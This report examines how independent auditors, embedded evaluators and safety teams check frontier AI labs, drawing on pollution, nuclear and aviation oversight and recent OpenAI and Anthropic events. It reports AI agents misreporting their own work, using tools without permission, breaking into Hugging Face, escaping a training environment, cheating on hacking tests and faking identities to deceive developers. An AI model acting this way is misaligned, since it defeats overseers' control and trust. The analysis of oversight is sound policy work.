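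The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. That is modest, but the experiment changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have produced lazy auditors instead of dishonest ones. The regulator's power to close a plant or have its electricity cut off probably mattered too, because it gave plant managers good reason to worry about an honest audit report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

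Most of this design could apply to an audit of safety staffing. Suppose an auditor knowingly accepts ten relabelled employees as safety staff, and a second team re-examines a random fifth of the personnel files. The second team has about an 89 percent chance of opening at least one of the ten files (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Re-checks would be less useful for judging the quality of a lab's danger tests, because competent evaluators can honestly disagree about that.

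Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms, whereas METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 technical staff combined in 2025. With five labs and three or four qualified evaluators, everyone would soon know everyone else, even if the state assigned the evaluators at random.

### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

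A legislature could save money by letting labs audit themselves and report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar program, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations and promise to prevent new ones. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to find out which ones kept such promises.

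Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

One explanation for why surveillance helped and threats didn't is that companies that volunteer often have managers who believe in the program, and regular inspections help those managers win arguments with colleagues. A company that signs up to escape a penalty, on this explanation, has what it wanted as soon as it joins. But regulators don't choose which facilities to watch at random, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between the facilities.

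These findings are discouraging for a staffing ratio that relies on self-certification, because the law would impose the commitment under threat of punishment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Their result about competitors is more hopeful, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator could watch all of them closely, and each lab would know its rivals faced the same scrutiny.

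### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They are federal employees who work at the plant every day. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the plant's owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors generally have to move to another site after seven years, which limits how attached they can become to the people they inspect.

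The industry pays for nearly all of this, because the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. But a plant can't choose its inspectors, set their pay, remove them or control what they publish. The NRC makes most inspection reports public, apart from those on security.

Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the most serious problems in the industry's recent history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had accumulated for years while inspectors were on site, and less than a centimeter of steel lining was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The General Accounting Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

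The NRC could also have found it sooner. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that a desire to reduce the owner's costs had largely driven that decision. Concern for those costs influenced senior officials even in a government agency, so having independently paid and appointed inspectors doesn't guarantee that their superiors will act.

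### Boeing employees working for the aviation regulator

Aircraft certification in the United States relies much more on insiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, and the FAA would need far more staff to do all the work itself. US airlines built an excellent safety record under this system.

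Its weaknesses became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft described a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

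In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that they told the agency. These employees had the technical knowledge and a formal duty to the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had fewer than 50 people to supervise about 1,500 such employees.

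A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each employee Boeing selected to do certification work on the agency's behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with that work. Boeing also changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that the change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs.

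Safety staff hired to meet a ratio would be in much the same position as Boeing's authorized employees, except that most wouldn't have a formal duty to the regulator.

### Internal audit with direct access to the board

A company can reduce this conflict without bringing in outsiders. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that AI labs should adopt a structure common in other large companies. The people who build and run the product manage its risks day to day, a specialist risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, so their findings don't have to pass through the chief executive.

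An internal auditor could, for example, check whether evaluators tested the version of a model that the company released, and whether anyone changed the evaluators' conclusions before the board saw them. Schuett thought internal audit could also reveal ineffective risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. That would help the part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle because the auditors already work for the company.

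Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are able to recognize bad practices. Managers can also ignore internal auditors' warnings, as TD Bank's did for years. Internal auditors seldom publish their findings, so customers and legislators may not hear of the warnings until prosecutors do.

### California's new laws and the ASSURE Act

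On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating outside AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

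Licensing auditors doesn't by itself require a lab to hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) explains that the April 2025 version of the bill set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under other state laws. In Illinois, by contrast, a law signed in July 2026 requires the major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop.

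On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Its strongest requirements would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to these companies. Developers would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

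Having the state assign assessors would remove the part of the conflict of interest that comes from labs choosing their own. The bill would also let California's emergency services office issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or disclose information about one. This could give an evaluator's warning some of the force that Gujarat's audit reports had, because a lab would know that the office could act on it.

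Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators, who could remove them or what they could publish. Those details could determine whether the evaluators resemble nuclear inspectors or Boeing's employees. The bill, AB 1, still has to pass both houses of the legislature, and a new governor would have to sign it because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

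Anthropic has started a voluntary version. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Access of this kind is a big change. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in early 2023 but then seems to have had no special access for some time, as *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* pointed out. Outsiders who did get access usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't learn about by testing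 only the model.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards, follow decisions about training and release, and speak directly with employees.

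Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that standard.

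METR's position is better. It is funded by donations, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay it for its recent assessment but did let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

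METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what those categories cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended significantly on it. Even when METR discloses a removal, readers can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

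### Whether METR is a real check

Some critics think the arrangement is worse than useless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for financial auditors.

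The comparison with bank supervisors is the weakest part of Anthropic's case. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Losing access could hurt an organization whose reputation depends on seeing what others can't as much as losing a fee, so control over access is also a way to influence an assessor.

The social ties would be hard to avoid in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's AI law, discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Those ties don't make the report's advice wrong, and a rule excluding everyone with friends or former colleagues at a lab might leave almost nobody qualified to inspect one.

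METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected a revised version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

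METR had access to private documents, so it could check Anthropic's public claims against them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public would probably never have known about the difference if an outsider hadn't read both versions.

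These examples count against the claim that METR is merely decorative, but they concern the wording of reports and the interpretation of a threshold. They don't show that Anthropic would keep METR inside the company after a finding that prevented a major release. In an earlier review, METR also acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's statements on trust, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game them.

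### Who controls each assessor

| Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can remove them | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | Report goes to the regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Not the plant | Report goes to the regulator |
| Nuclear resident inspector | NRC | NRC, from industry fees | NRC | Most inspection reports |
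| Boeing's authorized employee | Boeing, now with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA | Usually nothing |
| Internal auditor | The company, ideally its board | The company | Ideally the board | Usually nothing |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | No agreed standard |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, by ending access | Findings, after redactions |
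| AB 1 evaluator | California | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Of these models, the nuclear one would probably suit AI labs best. A state could charge every frontier developer a fee, assign evaluators for fixed terms and bar the labs from removing them. It could also let an official decide disputes over redactions, so that a company couldn't classify an embarrassing result as a trade secret. Labs have a legitimate interest in keeping their research methods from competitors, but they don't need to be the ones who decide what counts as a research method. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic planned to publish its own proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

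Independent evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around precise claims, but warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect the company's decisions.

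A staffing ratio would at least give evaluators a precise claim to check, but checking it would be a poor use of employee-level access, because an accountant can count the safety staff from outside. Embedded evaluators can use that access to find out whether anyone at the company listened to the safety staff.

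## When safety teams in AI labs have changed decisions and when they have not

No AI lab has worked under a safety staffing ratio, but OpenAI once promised something similar. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist.

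OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. The company said it would integrate the team's work into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Anonymous sources told *Fortune* that the team never got the share of compute OpenAI had promised it.

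### What the 20 percent pledge left out

The pledge had no clear definition. "Secured to date" seems to limit the base to the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought later. It is also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of that capacity in each of the four years or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four.

The difference is large when a company is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled every year, from 1 unit in 2023 to 8 in 2026, for a total of 15 units. Someone who read the headline as "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" would expect the team to get 3 units. The team would get 0.8 units, or 5.3 percent of the total, if it received a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year, and 0.2 units, or 1.3 percent, if that fifth were spread over the four years.

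The pledge also set no deadline before the end of the four years, so OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2023 and still said the chips would come later. When it closed the team, more than three years remained, so the pledge was never technically overdue.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had provided a fifth of its compute, because it hadn't disclosed the total. The public learned about the shortfall only because people talked to a reporter.

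A law could supply all three missing parts. But a staffing ratio wouldn't have detected this failure, because the Superalignment team had researchers, and an inspector would have counted them all toward the ratio even while they waited for chips.

### Safety teams that OpenAI closed

*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee within weeks of closing its Superalignment team, and that chief executive Sam Altman said he would lead a new team with the same charge. Altman later left the committee, which now has the power to halt a release. Formal authority over safety at OpenAI therefore increased after the company closed its best-known safety team.

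The people doing the daily work were less secure. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a different job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who said Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That October, Miles Brundage resigned as head of a team that advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI, and OpenAI dispersed the team. One reason Brundage gave for leaving was the limits on what he could publish.

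OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, about 16 months after creating it. The team had six or seven people, whose job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI moved them to other teams and made their leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. It described the change as routine reorganization at a fast-moving company.

That explanation is plausible for such a small team, and most of its members might not have counted as safety staff under a careful definition. But what happened also fits a pattern that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described in 2024. A technology company sets up an idealistic team and supports it for a while. Executives then lose interest and gradually cut its funding. Some members complain publicly, and the company breaks up the team and says everyone is now responsible for its work. Platformer saw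 versions of this at Meta and on Google's AI ethics team.

Reorganizations weaken ethics work even when nobody intends it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for building AI ethics into products. The workers described three main obstacles: product launches took priority over ethics, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to get things done. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

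The study predates most of today's large safety teams, and its subjects worked mainly on harms such as bias rather than the dangers that frontier evaluators test for. Frontier evaluators have made progress on one of the three obstacles, because they can now give executives a score. The other two have changed less. OpenAI reorganized again in July 2026 by merging safety and research, and whether that helped depends largely on who now controls the safety researchers' time and chips.

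### The model OpenAI didn't release

Safety staff at OpenAI had their clearest success two months after that merger. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the launch on September 28 because its researchers had found problems in internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

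Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that many customers would have wanted.

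The test results probably carried weight because they were easy to interpret. The evaluators only had to show that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model already on sale, not that it would cause a disaster. They don't seem to have relied on a published pass mark. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" did not specify what the bar was (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

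Outside pressure was also unusually strong. OpenAI had paused some of its training days earlier, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. No one can say whether the same scores would have stopped the launch with less outside pressure.

The decision seems unlikely to have been the publicity stunt some people suspected, because it had real costs. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson did object that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions at all, since it has strong financial reasons to release its best model and its competitors might not be as careful.

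GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have annoyed customers as well as worried safety researchers, though, so there were commercial arguments on both sides. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that served customers perfectly but could also help someone make a pathogen would be a harder test of the safety team's influence.

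The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's other stoppages in 2026 mostly followed incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay was longer for certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted the largest on August 28, after introducing new security requirements.

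A written threshold mattered too. OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The first Astra model was the first that OpenAI placed at this level, so it needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. While OpenAI only suspected that the model was this capable, it paused any internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security controls.

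The threshold stated precisely when OpenAI had to act but was much vaguer about when it had done enough. OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, based partly on tests that gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

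Britain's AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result after the release. Jackson reports that in its simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. For example, it invented fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do in real use. But the same problem could have made OpenAI's own tests look too reassuring, and safety staff with plenty of influence over a release can still approve the wrong model if they rely on misleading tests.

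On September 25, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a different incident on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

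Legal and political risk had been growing all month. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the Hugging Face break-in "could be considered a federal crime" and that the company might have limited an independent audit of it. But the White House wasn't pushing for a pause. According to Condon, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

These pauses are weaker evidence of the safety team's influence than the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because executives can recognize that breaking into another company is a problem without a safety researcher's help. OpenAI may want to act earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a full "safety case",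 an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Anthropic and Google have also held models back or restricted them, but mostly in earlier years.

| Decision | What seems to have given it force | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google kept its early chatbots from general release, partly because they didn't meet its safety and fairness standards | Internal standards and concern for its reputation | It launched Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared |
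| Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for research instead of selling it | The founders' own judgment | It released Claude in March 2023 |
| Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that it would help with weapons | A written threshold | It released the model with the safeguards |
| OpenAI delayed a downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it | It released the model about three weeks later |

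Google is the most instructive of these cases. Its reviewers were able to hold back a chatbot while no competitor had a popular one, but the company changed course within months of ChatGPT's success. With Claude Opus 4, a written threshold affected the decision even in a more competitive market. Anthropic's policy already specified what the company would do if evaluators couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, so they didn't have to convince anyone that it was. The policy required safeguards rather than an indefinite delay, which presumably made it easier to follow.

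### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Within days of dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was in a public dispute with its safety researchers, having dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

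ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which the researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

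OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI didn't say publicly what they had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their work required, and a company that has just had a series of security failures has good reason to enforce such rules. But without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

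The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who was right. Evaluators who aren't sure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, and METR can't investigate a company well if the employees who understand the problem are afraid to talk. The researchers warned that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI did let outside assessors, including METR, begin working inside the company in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

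OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi notes that these details come from Aschenbrenner himself. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about serious risks.

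A staffing ratio would not protect researchers in this position. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers and restore the same ratio the next day by hiring three others, who would know that their predecessors had been dismissed.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

Other safety staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

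Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply are hard to reconcile. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can stop one model after a bad test result and still have a culture that makes people reluctant to report problems.

Yoshua Bengio went further on October 8, 2026, when he urged safety researchers to quit in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. As lead author of a 2023 paper, he had asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

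Whether a safety researcher should leave a lab probably depends on the job. An evaluator whose results can stop a launch gives up more influence by leaving than a researcher whose warnings nobody reads. There is a reasonable case for leaving, because safety researchers make a lab look responsible and often make its models more useful, so they may speed up the race they worry about. A well-known researcher who resigns may also get more attention in a week than in years of internal memos. But somebody inside OpenAI had to run the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. If everyone who cared about the results had left, the company might have tested less thoroughly or explained the scores away.

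Growth can also weaken safety staff without anyone resigning. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, so the safety team once had colleagues elsewhere in the company who would take a warning seriously. A staffing ratio could keep the safety team growing with the company, but it couldn't preserve that attitude among everyone else. Anthropic says it remains committed to building AI systems that put safety first.

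### Researchers who are hard to replace

Some employees have influence because their employers need to keep them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 Axios report that elite researchers were pressing executives for stronger safety measures and more government oversight, and sometimes criticizing their employers in public. Competition for talent had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios linked the researchers' influence to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for an additional $25 million in political spending.

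Employees outside safety teams can have this kind of influence too. A star researcher who builds models can threaten to join a competitor, which a junior evaluator usually can't do. This influence can also work against caution. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 wanted the board to reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed.

Supporters rarely mention that a staffing ratio might spread some of this bargaining power to ordinary safety staff. Take the lab that reached 10 percent with 537 safety staff among 5,367 employees. If 100 of them resigned in protest, its ratio would fall to 8.3 percent, and it would be breaking the law until it hired 100 more. Managers would have a new reason to listen before anyone resigned. But the threat would work only if the law defined safety staff narrowly, because a lab that could replace its alignment researchers with content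 moderators would have little to fear from a walkout.

### Scoring companies on their promises

Disputes at one or two companies may not be typical of the industry. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024.

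The 16 companies scored an average of 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83.3 percent for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

One indicator in Wang and colleagues' study was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is close to asking whether those teams have influence. But companies could earn the point through their own documents, and the study deliberately excluded leaks and news reports. *Fortune*'s account of the Superalignment team not getting chips therefore couldn't affect OpenAI's score. OpenAI ranked first in the study, which ran to the end of 2024, although it closed two safety teams that year.

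The method can also be too harsh. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret gets a zero, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security may be a good reason for the secrecy. The scores are best read as a measure of how well companies document their promises. Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the design of the commitments, which were vaguely worded and included no way to monitor the results. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, made in the same month as the first White House commitments, had the same faults.

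Companies have since written more detailed promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessment helps show what a company has committed to, but a good framework does not prove good conduct.

### Successes that nobody hears about

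Outsiders can't see most of what a safety team achieves. If an evaluator finds that an unfinished model gives dangerous instructions, and engineers fix it the same week, the lab has no delay to announce and nobody has a reason to call a reporter. If managers reject the warning, the evaluator may resign and publicly explain why.

The public record can be badly distorted if outsiders hear about a larger share of refusals than of fixes. Suppose a lab's safety staff raise 100 serious problems in a year, and managers fix 90 and ignore 10. If outsiders hear about 2 percent of the fixes and half of the refusals, they will learn of about two successes and five failures. They would wrongly conclude that managers usually ignore the safety team.

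Some biases instead make safety teams look more influential than they are. Companies choose which pauses to announce, and much of what is known about OpenAI's pauses in 2026 comes from OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements can also hide refusals. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they declined to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

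Better evidence would have to come from audits that trace findings inside the labs. Even those audits would miss problems that safety staff never wrote down because they expected nobody to act on them.

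## Four versions of a staffing rule compared

Suppose a frontier lab with 5,000 employees plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its evaluators are testing whether the model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen. The lab decided beforehand that the model would fail if more than 20 percent of participants completed a key step with its help. With the final version, 31 percent complete it. Engineers need six weeks to fix the model and repeat the test, so the release would be four weeks late and the lab would lose $200 million in sales.

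What happens next may depend on which of four laws applies:

- **Rule A** is a 10 percent safety staffing ratio and nothing else.
- **Rule B** adds a safety officer who reports to the board, whom managers can't dismiss, and who can halt a release until the lab meets a named condition.
- **Rule C** adds independent auditors who trace how the lab made its decisions.
- **Rule D** has no ratio. The lab must write a safety plan and follow it, let outsiders test its models, and pay for any harm it causes.

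| Rule | Safety staff | Who can halt the release | Outsiders who know about the failed test before launch |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 500 | Chief executive | None |
| B | 500 | Safety officer, unless the board overrules | None |
| C | 500 | Safety officer, unless the board overrules | Auditor, if the lab must send its records before launch |
| D | 170 | Chief executive, or a regulator in an emergency | Outside evaluator |

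### A headcount and nothing else

Under rule A, the evaluators report the score to their manager, who works for the executive in charge of the launch. The executive replies that the test is noisy, asks for a quick patch and releases the model on time. Ignoring the test is legal, so the lab has nothing to evade at this point. Any evasion came earlier, when the lab relabelled staff to fill its quota. Random interviews could catch the relabelling, but no headcount check would reveal the failed test.

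The ratio may still have done some good, because a lab with 170 safety staff might not have tested the final version in time. In an invented example, 170 people would catch 60 percent of dangerous models before release and 500 would catch 80 percent. If managers act on 30 percent of the warnings, the extra staff raise the share of dangerous models that the lab fixes from 18 to 24 percent. If managers act on 70 percent, the same hiring raises the share from 42 to 56 percent, more than twice the gain.

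### A safety officer who can halt the release

Under rule B, the safety officer halts the release until the model scores below 20 percent on a retest. The chief executive can appeal to the board, which can overrule the officer if it gives written reasons.

The easiest way to get around the officer is to keep a bad result from reaching them. A product team could run the test itself and call the bad result a trial run, much as NASA's Marshall center kept its launch constraint from the shuttle program's managers. With access to an automatic log of every test, the officer would catch this.

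The lab could also claim that it isn't releasing the model. It might offer a "preview" to 200 customers, or let its own engineers use the model while the argument continues. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, closes part of this gap by counting internal use as deployment. A staffing law would need a similar definition that also covers previews.

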